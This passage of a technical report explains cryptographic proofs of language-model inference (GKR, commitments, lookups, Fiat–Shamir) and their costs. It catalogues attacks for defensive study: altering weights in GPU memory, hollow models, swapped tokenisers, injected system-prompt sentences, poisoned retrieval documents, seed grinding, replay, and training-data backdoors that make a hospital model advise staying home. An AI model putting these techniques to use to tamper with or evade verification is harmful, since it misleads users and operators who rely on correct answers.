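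*Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (Thaler, 2013) gave a protocol of this kind in which the prover multiplies the matrices by any method and then does extra work proportional only to *n*². Freivalds' test requires just as little extra work from the prover, but sum-check has an advantage when one multiplication feeds into another, because the verifier never needs to see the matrices in between. *SafetyNets* (2017) applied the same equation to the layers of a neural network running on an untrusted cloud server. Its verifier still needed the weights to evaluate their polynomial itself.

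### Working backwards through the layers

A claim about a layer's output thus becomes a claim about its input, which is the previous layer's output. In 2008, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum used this idea to build a general method, now known as the GKR protocol. It applies to any computation that can be written as layers of additions and multiplications.

The verifier first evaluates the claimed output's polynomial at a random point. One sum-check turns this into a claim about the last hidden layer at another random point, a second sum-check moves the claim back one more layer, and so on until it reaches the input. The verifier knows the input, which for a language model is the prompt, so it can check the last claim directly. If the output was wrong, each sum-check will almost certainly produce another false claim one layer further back, until the prover has to make a false claim about the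 input, which the verifier can detect.

An addition or a multiplication takes two numbers from the layer before, so a sum-check can end with claims about two points of that layer. If the number of claims doubled at every layer, 30 layers would produce more than a billion. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes the usual remedy. The prover sends a polynomial that gives the layer's values along a curve through both points. The verifier checks the polynomial against the two claims, chooses a random point on the curve, and keeps only the claim about that point.

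*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer separately and links the proofs with a chain of SHA-256 hashes, much as AEX links the pieces of an answer. The commitment to one layer's output has to match the commitment to the next layer's input. Because the layers are proved separately, different machines can work on them at the same time.

### Polynomial commitments to the weights

Each matrix product also leaves a claim about the weights to check, like *b*(4, 3) = 16 in the example. Customers do not have the weights, and reading billions of them for each answer would be inefficient even for an operator's own verifier. A polynomial commitment allows the claim to be checked without reading the weights. It is a short value that fixes an entire polynomial, and the owner can later reveal the polynomial's value at any point with evidence that it is correct. *FairZK* (2025), a paper on proofs about model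 fairness, uses one to check the final claim of the GKR protocol.

Some polynomial commitments use elliptic curves and give very short proofs, but a large quantum computer could break them. Others need only hash functions. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a hash-based system that proves the answers of Qwen2.5-32B and two other open models. Before deploying a model, the operator encodes its weights with an error-correcting code that doubles their length. The encodings of two different sets of weights differ in more than half of their positions. The operator then hashes the encoded weights, hashes those hashes together in groups, and repeats this until only a few values are left. The result is a Merkle tree, and a short list of hashes is enough to show that a given piece of data belongs to it.

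To open the commitment at a point, the prover folds the list of weights in half repeatedly. Each fold replaces each pair of neighbours (*u*, *v*) with (1 − *r*)*u* + *rv*, where *r* is one coordinate of the point. For example, the entries of *B* form the list (5, 6, 7, 8). Folding with *r* = 3 gives (8, 10), and folding that with *r* = 4 gives 16, which is the value the verifier wanted. The prover applies matching folds to the encoded list, and the verifier checks at random positions whether each fold follows from the one before. Solberg's verifier checks 153 positions, which is enough because the code spreads a change in a single weight over more than half of the encoded list.

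In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, Wang (2025), who did not write NanoZK, says a verifier must establish for every matrix product in a model that the input is the output of the previous step, the multiplication is correct, and the weights match the commitment. The attacks described earlier violated different conditions. Eclypsium changed the weights, and the GPUBreach group disabled an instruction in the multiplication code. A proof that covers all three conditions would expose either change, provided that the operator made the commitment from a clean copy of the weights.

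### Converting the model to integers

Sum-check works with exact equations, but language models normally run on floating-point numbers, which computers round after almost every operation. The rounding depends on the order in which a GPU adds the numbers, which can change with the software and with how many requests the server handles at once. The same prompt and weights can therefore give slightly different results. If a difference changes one token, all the later tokens may change too.

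The operator therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only integers and has exactly one correct result at each step. In Sable, the weights are whole numbers from −127 to 127, and each column has a separate power of two as its scale. Activations have up to 24 bits. This is a form of quantisation, but Solberg also has to define every rounding step, normalisation and token choice in integers. The server has to run this integer model when it answers users, because the proof does not cover the original. On a standard set of texts, the original and integer versions of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions.

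Checking integer arithmetic in a finite field creates a problem because numbers in the field wrap around. For example, 3 + 5 = 1 modulo 7. If a proof only checked equations in the field, a cheating prover could use a result that is correct modulo *p* but wrong as an ordinary number. Solberg uses a prime just below 2³¹ and shows for each step that the numbers stay too small to wrap. In the linear layers, for instance, a sum has at most 2¹⁵ terms of at most 127² each, so it stays below 2²⁹. Systems that use fields of around 256 bits have much more room, but their arithmetic is slower.

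### Lookup arguments for everything else

Some parts of a language model are not sums of products. Softmax turns scores into probabilities, and is also used inside each layer to set how much weight each earlier token gets. It needs exponentials and a division. Normalisation rescales a list of numbers to a standard size and needs a square root. Activation functions, such as GELU and SiLU, apply a fixed nonlinear function to each number.

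A proof can sometimes avoid such operations by checking the result in reverse. To confirm that *c* is *a* divided by *b*, the verifier only needs to know that *b* × *c* = *a*. Wang's system for the DeepSeek model treats the square root similarly. For example, showing that 9² ≤ 90 < 10² is enough to prove that 9 is the square root of 90 rounded down.

For exponentials and activation functions, the prover uses a lookup argument. Everyone agrees in advance on a table of all valid pairs of inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table. This is practical because the inputs are integers from a limited range. NanoZK uses tables with 65,536 entries each, and the table values for GELU and SiLU differ from the exact ones by less than 0.03% on average. To compute softmax in Sable, the prover first finds the largest score in a row and subtracts each score from it. A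 table then gives the exponential of each difference as an integer between 0 and 1,024. The prover adds these up, and another table gives the reciprocal needed for the division.

Checking millions of lookups one by one would be slow, so the prover combines them into a single equation. In the version Solberg uses, called LogUp, the values used are *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, the table contains the values *v*, and *m*ᵥ is the number of times the prover used *v*:

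Σᵢ 1/(*Z* − *a*ᵢ) = Σᵥ *m*ᵥ/(*Z* − *v*)

Suppose the table contains 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the prover used 3 twice and 5 once. Both sides then equal 2/(*Z* − 3) + 1/(*Z* − 5). If the prover had used 4, which is not in the table, the left side would contain the term 1/(*Z* − 4), which nothing on the right could match. The prover commits to all the values and counts, the verifier picks a random *Z*, and the prover uses the GKR protocol to prove the two sums. To handle pairs of inputs and outputs, the prover first merges each pair into one number using another random challenge.

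Wrapping causes a problem here too. If a prover used the same wrong value exactly *p* times, the terms would add up to *p*/(*Z* − *a*), which is zero in the field, so the error would not affect the equation. Large models use enough lookups for this to be possible. Running 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B takes about 700 billion lookups, while Solberg's prime is only about 2 billion. He therefore splits the lookups into groups of at most 2³⁰ and counts each group separately.

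Tables also help with rounding. Dividing 300 by 16 and rounding down gives 18 with a remainder of 12, which the prover can show with the equation 300 = 18 × 16 + 12. But 300 = 17 × 16 + 28 is also true, so the prover must also show that the remainder lies between 0 and 15 by looking it up in a table of the permitted values.

### The Fiat–Shamir transformation

In the scheme described so far, the prover and the verifier have to exchange messages. By Solberg's count, a single proof in Sable involves about a million challenges. If each one required a 50-millisecond round trip over the internet, the exchange would take about 14 hours. Nobody else could rely on the result either, because an outsider cannot tell whether the verifier chose its challenges at random.

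The Fiat–Shamir transformation replaces the verifier's random challenges with hashes. Whenever the protocol requires a challenge, the prover hashes everything it has sent so far and uses the result. The prover cannot predict the hash before choosing its message, and changing the message changes the challenge. The verifier later recomputes the same hashes and runs the usual checks. The whole exchange becomes one file that the server can send with the answer and that anyone can check at any time. An operator could store these files and examine them after a suspected break-in.

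*Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026), which applies GKR to transformers, the standard design for language models, requires the hash that produces each challenge to cover the entire preceding transcript. If the hash left out part of the transcript, the prover could see the challenge first and then adjust that part, just as a prover who knew the vector in advance could choose errors that cancel.

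The transformation also weakens the guarantee somewhat. In the interactive version, even a prover with unlimited computing power will almost certainly fail to convince the verifier of a false statement. After the transformation, convincing proofs of false statements exist, but finding one should take an infeasible amount of computing. Cryptographers call this an argument rather than a proof, although most writing on AI uses "proof" for both. The standard analysis treats the hash function as perfectly random, which no real function is.

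### The chance that a false claim passes

The soundness error is the largest probability that a false claim passes the check. For one sum-check it is at most:

ε = *n* · *d* / |F|

The error is *nd*/|F|, where *n* is the number of rounds, *d* is the highest degree in any variable and |F| is the number of elements in the field from which the challenges are drawn. For example, multiplying a matrix with 8,192 columns by one with 8,192 rows takes 13 rounds. The degree is 2 because the protocol multiplies two polynomials of degree one, so the error is 26/|F|.

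Sable does most of its arithmetic in a field with 2,130,706,433 elements. If the challenges came from this field, a false product would pass about once in 82 million attempts. That might be good enough in a live conversation, where every failed attempt would alert the verifier. With Fiat–Shamir, though, a cheating prover can try out different messages in private until the hash happens to give a favourable challenge, and 82 million attempts are well within reach. Solberg therefore takes the challenges for the sum-checks from a larger field, whose elements are groups of four of these numbers. It has about 2¹²⁴ elements, and the error becomes:

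ε = 26 / 2¹²⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻³⁶

A full proof contains many sum-checks, and their errors add up. But even a million rounds of degree 3 would bring the total to only about 1.4 × 10⁻³¹. Wang similarly estimates that NanoZK's total error for a model with 32 layers is at most about 3 × 10⁻³⁷, if the error for each layer is at most 2⁻¹²⁸.

The random inspections of the commitment can also fail. Including them, Solberg calculates an error of 2⁻¹⁰³, or about 10⁻³¹, for any one round of the complete protocol. This figure accounts for a puzzle that the prover must solve on each attempt, using about a billion hashes, before it can learn which positions the verifier will inspect. An attacker can retry in private, so its chance of success is at most the error multiplied by the number of hashes it can compute. With 2⁷⁰ hashes, more than a billion trillion, that chance is at most 2⁻³³, or about 1 in 9 billion.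 In practice, a programming mistake in the prover or the verifier is a much more likely cause of failure.

### Zero knowledge and secret weights

A sound proof can still reveal too much about a model's weights. Each of Sable's proofs shows the verifier a small part of the encoded weights, and the encoding is designed so that any half of it is enough to reconstruct the rest. Solberg calculates that a client who collected about 19,000 proofs could work out every weight in the model, so he recommends the current system only for models whose weights are already public.

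A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing except that the claim is true. The prover can achieve this by masking its messages with random ones, a method covered in Thaler's book. Before the sum-check starts, the prover commits to a random polynomial *h* and states its sum. The verifier picks a random number ρ, and the two sides run the protocol on *f* + ρ*h* instead of *f*. The verifier can still check the total, but the random polynomial hides the individual messages. The commitment to the weights needs separate protection so that opening it at a few points reveals nothing about them.

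*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for companies that want to prove which model they ran without publishing its weights. Anthropic's FlashProve also hides the weights. Solberg, comparing it with Sable, reports that each FlashProve commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs, whereas a Sable commitment can be reused any number of times because Sable does not try to hide anything. Zero-knowledge proofs do not hide the user's prompt from the operator, whose server has to read the prompt to answer it.

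An honest operator that checks the proofs on its own clean machine does not need zero-knowledge proofs, because that machine may hold the weights. It would need them only if customers or outside auditors also checked the proofs. But even if proofs without zero knowledge stay inside the company, an intruder who stole enough of them could reconstruct the model.

### The statement that a proof of inference certifies

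A proof of computation guarantees only the statement it proves. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) gives the basic form of this statement. The architecture, the input *x*, the output *y* and the commitment to the weights are public, and the weights *W* are private. The verifier accepts exactly when there are weights that match the commitment and make the architecture produce *y* from *x*. This is enough for a single run of the model, but a chatbot's answer involves many runs and some random choices, so it needs a fuller statement, such as the one Solberg gives.

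The public part consists of the integer model *F*, the commitment *C*, the decoding policy (the temperature, the maximum length and the end markers), the prompt *x*, the answer *y* with its tokens *y*₁ to *y*_G, and a random number *n* that the client chose. The sampling seed *r* is a hash of *n*, *C*, *x* and the policy. The proof certifies that the prover knows weights *W* for which all of the following hold:

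1. *C* is a commitment to *W*.
2. For every *t* from 1 to *G*, *y*ₜ is the token that *F* selects with the weights *W* and the seed *r* when it reads the prompt followed by *y*₁ to *y*ₜ₋₁.
3. No token before the last is an end marker, and the last token either is one or brings the answer to the maximum length.

The statement includes the word "knows" because the prover has to show that it actually has the weights. Proving only that suitable weights exist would mean little, since a hash is much shorter than the weights and many different sets of weights could in principle have the same commitment. The prover should also be unable to find a second set that matches the commitment.

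The third condition prevents an attacker from cutting an answer short. Without it, any opening part of a correct answer would also count as correct, so an attacker could shorten "Stay at home unless the pain gets worse" to "Stay at home" and still supply a valid proof.

The second condition covers the whole answer. Because the answer is already known, the prover can run it through the model together with the prompt in a single pass, which is faster than generating it again one token at a time. The prover then proves the choice of each token in the answer. For a prompt of 100 tokens and an answer of 50, the pass covers 149 positions, since the model never takes the last token as input. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also certifies complete answers, for the small models GPT-2 and Gemma 3, and describes zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token.

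The client's random number prevents an attacker from picking a seed that gives the output they want. In the hospital example, the unaltered model gives "home" a probability of 27%. An attacker who could choose the seed would find one that produces "home" after about four tries on average, and the proof would be valid because the model had not been changed. When the seed depends on a number that the hospital's software has just chosen, the attacker gets only one try.

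With the seed fixed this way, an attacker who raises the logit for "home" in GPU memory can still make the server produce the wrong answer, but not a valid proof of it. The attacker can also send the answer with no proof, so the hospital's software has to treat a missing proof like an invalid one.

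## What a valid proof leaves uncovered

Suppose the hospital's software rejects every answer that arrives without a valid proof. An attacker who cannot forge proofs will look for changes that keep the proved statement true. The proof shows only that its public values, such as the prompt, the answer and the commitment to the weights, are consistent with each other. It doesn't show where those values came from, so the hospital has to check that separately.

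### The weights behind the commitment

A customer cannot tell from a commitment what kind of model it belongs to. *Hollow-LLM Attack* calls the guarantee "commitment-relative" because a proof ties the answer to whatever weights the provider committed to, whether or not anyone has tested them. The paper finds that a dishonest provider can declare a large model, commit to weights that make it behave exactly like a much smaller one, and serve customers from the small one while every proof remains valid. The proof system works correctly in this case, but a valid proof is not evidence of the model's size.

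The remedy is to bind each proof to weights that someone has evaluated. An evaluator tests the model, computes the commitment from the same weights file, and signs a record containing the commitment, the architecture and the test results. The customer's software accepts a proof only if its commitment matches the signed one, so customers get the model that was tested. If a provider switches to hollow weights after the tests, the commitment no longer matches and the software rejects the proof. A provider could submit hollow weights for testing, but the record would then show the small model's scores, and the evaluator can also inspect the weights.

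Some providers will not give their weights to an evaluator. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes an alternative by South and colleagues, in which the provider proves that its private model reaches a stated score on a public benchmark. If this proof and the proofs for individual answers use the same commitment, the score applies to the model that customers are using. The provider could still have trained the model on the benchmark questions, so the proof is weaker evidence than a test by an independent evaluator with its own questions.

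*Hollow-LLM Attack* also considers making providers prove that their weight matrices are not mostly zeros. It concludes that these extra proofs would be expensive and that an attacker might find other weights that pass. The conference reviewers questioned whether anyone would bother with the attack. Customers often judge a model by its answers rather than its size, a large exaggeration might be noticeable, and a small one might save little money.

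An intruder may be able to replace an honest operator's commitment to its model weights. In NanoZK, the verifier compares the commitment with the model identity the provider announced. If the intruder can change that announcement, the verifier will accept proofs for the intruder's model. The key that signs commitments should therefore not be on the servers that run the model, or anywhere an intruder could reach from them.

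### Text before and after the model

A separate program, the tokeniser, converts between text and token numbers. If an attacker swaps two entries in the tokeniser's table, so that the number for "hospital" appears on the screen as "home", the model still computes the right number and the proof is valid, but the user reads the wrong word. NanoZK commits to the input by hashing its embedding, the list of numbers that the model looks up for each token. The tokeniser runs before this step, so the hash doesn't cover the conversion from text to tokens.

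The hospital can close this gap with little computation by running the tokeniser itself, using a copy whose hash the operator has signed together with the commitment to the weights. For data preparation in general, Balan and colleagues suggest instead starting the proof from the raw data and including the conversion in it. This makes the proof larger, but it may be necessary when the conversion is more complicated, as with a compressed image.

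The operator puts a system prompt in front of the nurse's question, and an intruder could add a sentence to that system prompt telling the model to recommend rest at home. The server would then produce a valid proof for the altered prompt. The hospital can detect this if it knows the approved system prompt and checks that the prompt in the proof is that text followed by the nurse's question.

An operator that keeps its system prompt secret, as operators often do, can publish a commitment to the approved text and prove that the hidden part of the prompt matches it. This adds work to the proof. Wang estimates that computing a SHA-256 hash inside the proof takes about 25,000 additional constraints, the equations that a proof has to satisfy, and designed NanoZK to avoid this. The check is easier for an operator that checks its own servers, because its verifier can read the system prompt.

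Many services also search a collection of documents and add what they find to the prompt. If an attacker changes the hospital's guideline on chest pain in that collection, an unaltered model will correctly follow the false guideline. If authors signed each document when they approved it, the signatures would expose the change. But an attacker who compromised the search program could make it return a genuine but outdated guideline or leave out the relevant one, and the signatures would not reveal this. To detect it, the operator would need to rerun the search or prove that the program ran correctly.

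Tool results raise the same problem. A model might call a program to fetch a patient's latest blood test, and the server then adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. Each step needs a proof, and the verifier has to check that the text carried between steps is unchanged. The laboratory's computer can sign the blood test so that the server cannot change it undetected, but the signature should also cover the patient and the request. Otherwise an attacker could substitute another patient's correctly signed result.

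### Sampling and repeated attempts

*Hollow-LLM Attack* describes a public, committed seed. Whoever picks the seed could try several before committing to one. The client's random number prevents this, but the seed also depends on the prompt and the decoding policy, so some ways to influence the draw remain.

An intruder could, for instance, add a space to the system prompt, which hardly changes the model's probabilities but gives a completely different seed. If each harmless variant of the prompt has a 27% chance of producing "home", an intruder who tries ten has a 96% chance of getting it at least once. The verifier therefore has to check the entire prompt, including the spaces, and reject any part that the server was free to choose.

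The hospital's software also has to compare the temperature in the proof with the approved value. In the hospital example, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the probability of "home" from 27% to 38%, and the proof would correctly record the new temperature whether or not it was approved.

An intruder can also interrupt the connection whenever the model chooses "hospital". If the hospital's software then resends the question with a new random number, the intruder gets another chance at a different answer. The software should resend the old number instead, so that the correct answer stays the same, and raise an alarm if the failures continue.

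### Old answers and withdrawn models

A proof that an answer follows from a question remains valid indefinitely. An intruder can therefore record an answer with its proof and send both again later when somebody asks the same question. This is called a replay. Wang lists cached answers among the ways a provider can cheat. NanoZK's main protocol checks the weights, the layers and the output, but none of these checks depends on when the server did the computation.

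If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, replaying an old proof may do no harm. But when answers vary, an attacker can collect a hundred valid answers and replay the worst. A fresh random number from the client prevents this. The old proof contains an old number, so the hospital's software rejects it.

The random number does not prevent an intruder from running an old model. If the operator withdraws a version that gives bad advice about chest pain and an intruder loads it again, the server can produce new proofs that match the old commitment. Balan and colleagues point out a similar gap in a system that proves a model has "unlearned" someone's personal data. Users of that system cannot verify that the operator serves the updated model. The customer's software needs a signed list of current commitments, with an expiry date so that an intruder cannot send it an old list.

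### The integer model and the model that was tested

The developer usually tests a floating-point model, while the proof covers an integer version of it. In Solberg's comparison, the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B sometimes differed in their most likely next token. Many of these differences may be harmless, such as a choice between two synonyms, but safety test results for the floating-point model do not automatically apply to the integer one.

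Other conversions are closer to the original model. Wang replaced the functions that are hard to prove with lookup tables, and perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text, changed by less than 0.0001 in all six combinations of model and dataset. But perplexity was averaged over ordinary text, so the converted model could still reverse its advice on a rare question.

Cryptographers have begun to work on proofs about the original calculation. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, adapt the GKR protocol so that both the prover and the verifier can round their numbers. Let *f*(*x*) be the exact result and *y* the claimed one. Their protocol uses two thresholds, Δ₀ and a larger one, Δ:

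- If |*y* − *f*(*x*)| ≤ Δ₀, the verifier accepts an honest prover.
- If |*y* − *f*(*x*)| > Δ, the verifier almost certainly rejects.

The protocol guarantees nothing for errors between the two. A verifier that rounds has to tolerate small mismatches at every step, and a cheating prover could use this tolerance to shrink a large error a little in each round until it looked like ordinary rounding. Das and colleagues therefore set the tolerances backwards, starting from the input layer, so that an output error above Δ will almost certainly still exceed the tolerance at each later step. They also choose all the challenges from complex numbers of absolute value 1, for which they can bound the errors. The protocol needs more precision for deeper circuits.

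This theoretical result applies to circuits made of additions and multiplications, but a language model also needs exponentials and square roots. A numerical tolerance also gives a cheating prover some freedom in choosing tokens. If each logit may be wrong by up to 0.01, the prover can reverse the order of two tokens whose logits are 2.00 and 1.99.

For now, the simplest remedy is to run the full set of tests on the integer model and sign the commitment to that version. The signed record should also include a hash of the equations used in the proof. Balan and colleagues note that users otherwise have to trust that these equations faithfully represent the model.

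### The 2025 attack on Fiat–Shamir

All of this assumes that an attacker cannot produce a valid proof of a false statement. In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that this assumption can fail when the GKR protocol uses the Fiat–Shamir transformation, which replaces the verifier's random challenges with hashes. According to *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026), they construct, for every hash function, a circuit for which the verifier accepts a false result. The circuit depends on the hash function, but switching to a different function does not solve the problem because a circuit can be constructed for that one too.

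Experts disagree somewhat about how alarming this is. Earlier failures of this kind involved protocols that researchers had designed to fail, but *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) describes the newly affected protocols as natural and already in use. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Schneier (2025) calls the situations "still highly contrived" but also says the result makes a general proof of security for Fiat–Shamir impossible.

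The published attack requires the attacker to choose the circuit, so it does not directly apply to inference with an ordinary language model. The hospital's operator fixed the model's architecture before the intruder arrived, and the verifier accepts proofs only for that architecture. The attack would be a more serious concern for a service that runs programs uploaded by customers and proves the results.

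Fenzi extends the attack to systems in which a program generates the equations to be proved. If the first challenge depends only on the program, an attacker who wrote the program may be able to prepare a convincing transcript before the equations are fixed. He proposes deriving the first challenge from the generated equations instead, and proves that the system is then as sound as if someone had supplied those equations directly. This does not fix GKR for circuits an attacker has chosen, so the operator still has to control the circuit.

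An operator that checks its own servers could avoid Fiat–Shamir by having its verifier send real random challenges, although only the operator could rely on the result. Sable's million round trips are too slow over the internet, but they would take only 100 seconds inside a data centre where each takes a tenth of a millisecond. Das and colleagues also describe a two-message protocol that does not use Fiat–Shamir, though it too is theoretical.

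### Errors in proof software

Programming mistakes can also allow false proofs. If the programmer forgets the range check on the remainder of a division, for example, the verifier will accept a wrong quotient. Cryptographers call such a system under-constrained. Correct answers still pass, so ordinary testing does not reveal the mistake.

Developers also have a reason to remove checks, because every check adds to the proving time. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (2026) found that checks on intermediate values accounted for up to 48.7% of the constraints in the machine-learning circuits it examined. Some of these checks are redundant because other constraints already guarantee the same thing, but removing one that is needed lets false results pass verification.

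Developers may also be tempted to take shortcuts with Fiat–Shamir. *zkComposer* (2026) points out that the proof of one layer cannot begin until the earlier proofs in the sequence are complete, because each hash has to cover the whole transcript so far. A developer could do more of the work in parallel by leaving some messages out of the hash, but this would weaken the proof.

These mistakes occur in practice. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested four general-purpose proof-building toolchains by inserting false intermediate values and checking whether the software accepted them. It found 13 bugs, seven of which could make a false statement pass. In one case, the software omitted constraints after a return statement, a common programming instruction. The developers fixed six of the seven. Cantina's *The 2026 Guide to Securing ZKPs* reports several critical flaws disclosed in 2025 in software that was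 in use, and warns that such failures can be hard to notice. Cantina sells security reviews, but the bugs in *Lie to Me* support its point.

Software for machine learning has the same weakness. EZKL converts models into proof systems. Balan and colleagues considered it the most mature open-source option in 2025, though not yet ready for production. According to EZKL's *Security* page, an under-constrained circuit could lead a verifier to accept a false statement even if the model has no flaw. Trail of Bits' *Zkonduit EZKL* (2025) describes a security review of the program that took 11 weeks of work.

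Developers can look for errors in a proof system through reviews, deliberate attempts to cheat it, and computer-checked mathematics. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* uses computer-checked mathematics for the central part of one system, but excludes Fiat–Shamir and the circuits that compute hashes. An operator can also rerun the integer model for a few answers on a clean machine. If a rerun gives a different answer from one that has a valid proof, the software contains an error.

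### Models poisoned before the commitment

Suppose an attacker used the training data to plant a backdoor in the hospital's model, which makes it recommend staying at home whenever a question contains a certain phrase. The operator, unaware of this, commits to the finished weights. When the phrase appears, the server runs the model correctly and answers "home". The proof is valid because the weights match the commitment and the answer follows from them. If the server had given the right medical advice instead, the proof would be invalid, because these weights do not produce that advice.

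A better proof of inference cannot solve this problem, and Wang states that NanoZK does not aim to address poisoned data or verify training. A proof of training shows that the weights result from a stated training procedure and a committed dataset. Balan and colleagues describe ZKAUDIT, a system that can link such a proof to proofs of individual answers. An intruder who changed the weights during training could not then produce a valid proof.

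A valid proof of training would not show whether the dataset was poisoned. If the attacker's documents were already in the training data when the operator committed to it, honest training would produce both a poisoned model and a valid proof. The operator would also have to show where the documents came from and how it filtered them. Balan and colleagues identify this stage as one of the main gaps in current methods. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey, treats as an open question which statements about training are both useful and feasible to prove.

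Commitments help after someone discovers the poisoned data. The operator can check whether a suspicious document was in the committed dataset and use stored proofs to identify which answers came from the affected weights. But finding the backdoor requires examining the data or testing the model.

### Coverage by type of alteration

The table assumes that the verifier has the correct commitment and that the proof software works, except in the rows about those two problems.

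| Alteration | What the proof detects | What else the verifier or operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights changed in the file or in GPU memory after the commitment | The change, if it affects the answer | A rule that rejects missing proofs |
| Changed calculation code | Any wrong result | The same rule |
| Answer changed on its way to the user | The change, because the answer is part of the statement | Software close to the user that checks the proof |
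| Different or hollow model behind a new commitment | Nothing | A signed record linking the commitment to evaluated weights |
| Changed tokeniser | Nothing, if the proof starts and ends with token numbers | A trusted tokeniser on the user's side, or a proof of the conversion |
| Changed system prompt | A mismatch with the prompt in the statement | The approved text, or a commitment to it |
| False documents or tool results | Nothing, if they are in the prompt in the statement | Signatures from the source, and a check on the search program |
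| Manipulated sampling | Any departure from the stated seed and policy | A random number from the client, a fixed policy and prompt, and the same number for retries |
| Replay of an old answer | Nothing, if the statement has no fresh number | A new random number for each question |
| Return to a withdrawn model | Nothing, if the verifier still accepts the old commitment | A signed list of current commitments with an expiry date |
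| Difference between the integer and floating-point models | Nothing | Tests of the integer model itself |
| False proof through Fiat–Shamir | Nothing | A circuit that the attacker cannot choose, a first challenge derived from the full equations, or live challenges |
| False proof through a software error | Nothing | Security reviews, tests with false values, computer-checked proofs and occasional recomputation |
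| Model poisoned before the commitment | Nothing | Checks on the training data, tests for backdoors and, for changes during training, a proof of training |

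## Measured cost of proving a language model's output

Many of the checks that must accompany a proof, such as comparing the system prompt with an approved text, take very little computation, but producing the proof takes a lot. In published proving times for language models, some systems appear to be thousands of times faster than others. Part of the difference is real progress. The rest arises because some groups proved a complete answer, while others proved only the choice of a single token or one layer of a model.

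### From the first compilers to zkGPT

The first general tools, such as EZKL, were compilers that convert existing models. While developing NanoZK, Zhaohui Wang tested EZKL on a computer with 64 gigabytes of memory. EZKL took 19 seconds to prove a single feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, in a toy model with a width of 64 (the number of values the model keeps for each token). It ran out of memory before reaching the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which has a width of 768 and 124 million parameters. ZKML, a compiler from 2024, could handle GPT-2 but took about an hour on an ordinary processor.

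zkLLM, also from 2024, used a GPU and much larger models. It needed about 803 seconds for one forward pass of a model with 13 billion parameters, plus the time to commit to the weights, which an operator only has to do once per model. Researchers disagree about how much of the model this covers. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, describe it as a proof of correct inference, while Gailly and colleagues say zkLLM deals only with specific components such as softmax. Either way, the time covers only one token of an answer.

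Qu and colleagues then cut the proving time for GPT-2 to below 25 seconds with zkGPT, which they report is 185 times faster than ZKML. *zkComposer* later reported that zkGPT took 147.7 seconds for a text of 64 tokens on a machine with 192 processor cores. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because proving time depends on the hardware and the length of the text. Running the model without a proof took 94.55 milliseconds on the 192-core machine, so the proof took about 1,560 times as long.

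### Memory and parallel proving

zkGPT's proving time stopped falling at 16 threads because the processor cores were waiting for data from memory. The prover needs 240.5 gigabytes of memory for 64 tokens and 532.4 gigabytes for 256, while an H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 gigabytes.

zkComposer divides the proof into pieces, each of which covers a few consecutive layers or a stretch of the text. The prover first works through the model once and commits to the activations at each boundary. These commitments link neighbouring pieces, much as in NanoZK, and different cores can then prove the pieces at the same time.

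Proving the pieces in parallel cut GPT-2's proving time by a factor of up to 4.83 when the researchers split the proof by layers, and up to 6.84 when they also split the text. An operator short of memory can instead prove the pieces one after another, which reduces peak memory by a factor of up to 8.1 but loses the parallel speed-up. If the 6.84-fold speed-up applied to the 64-token text, proving would still take about 22 seconds.

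### Proofs of complete answers

Each zkGPT proof supports the choice of one token, so for a 500-token answer the server would have to make 500 proofs, each covering all the text up to that point. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) avoid this repetition in *zkAgent* by proving the finished text in a single pass. Proving 512 tokens of GPT-2 text took 0.40 seconds per token, or nearly three and a half minutes in total, which they report is 767 times faster than zkGPT. Verification time fell even more, from 73 minutes to 0.42 seconds, because the verifier checks one proof instead of hundreds.

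zkAgent, a preprint, also covers the tools that a model calls. It links each tool result to a separate proof, which shows either that the result came over an authenticated connection or that the right program produced it. This closes much of the gap that tool results leave in an ordinary proof of inference. For a real session with a coding assistant, proving everything took 99.74 seconds and checking it 0.28 seconds.

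DeepProve, by Gailly and colleagues, also proves complete answers, and it has passed peer review at CCS, a leading security conference. It proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, and verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raised the rate to 1,855 tokens a minute. For GPT-2, DeepProve takes 0.34 seconds per token and zkAgent takes 0.40. This similarity makes both figures more believable, although the two groups used different machines.

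According to Gailly and colleagues' description of DeepProve's code, the proof ends with the most likely next token, so it fits a service that always picks that token. The hospital's service samples its tokens, so it would also need a proof that the sampling was done correctly. This should add little computation, since sampling is a tiny part of the whole.

### Single layers and very large models

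NanoZK's published measurements cover parts of a model. The largest complete layer that Zhaohui Wang measured had a width of 128 and took 94.2 seconds to prove. At a width of 256, the combined proof did not fit in memory, and the attention part alone, which lets each token draw on earlier ones, took 184 seconds to prove. The figures for GPT-2 are projections that assume a GPU would do the main cryptographic operation 15 to 30 times faster. They come to about 68 seconds per layer and 14 minutes for all 12 layers, or 2 minutes with 12 GPUs working at once. Wang clearly labels them as projections, but readers could easily mistake them for benchmarks in a comparison that omits the label.

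The proofs are small, about 83 kilobytes for 12 layers, but the time to verify the attention part rose from 13 milliseconds at a width of 16 to 3.4 seconds at a width of 256. GPT-2 is three times as wide as the latter.

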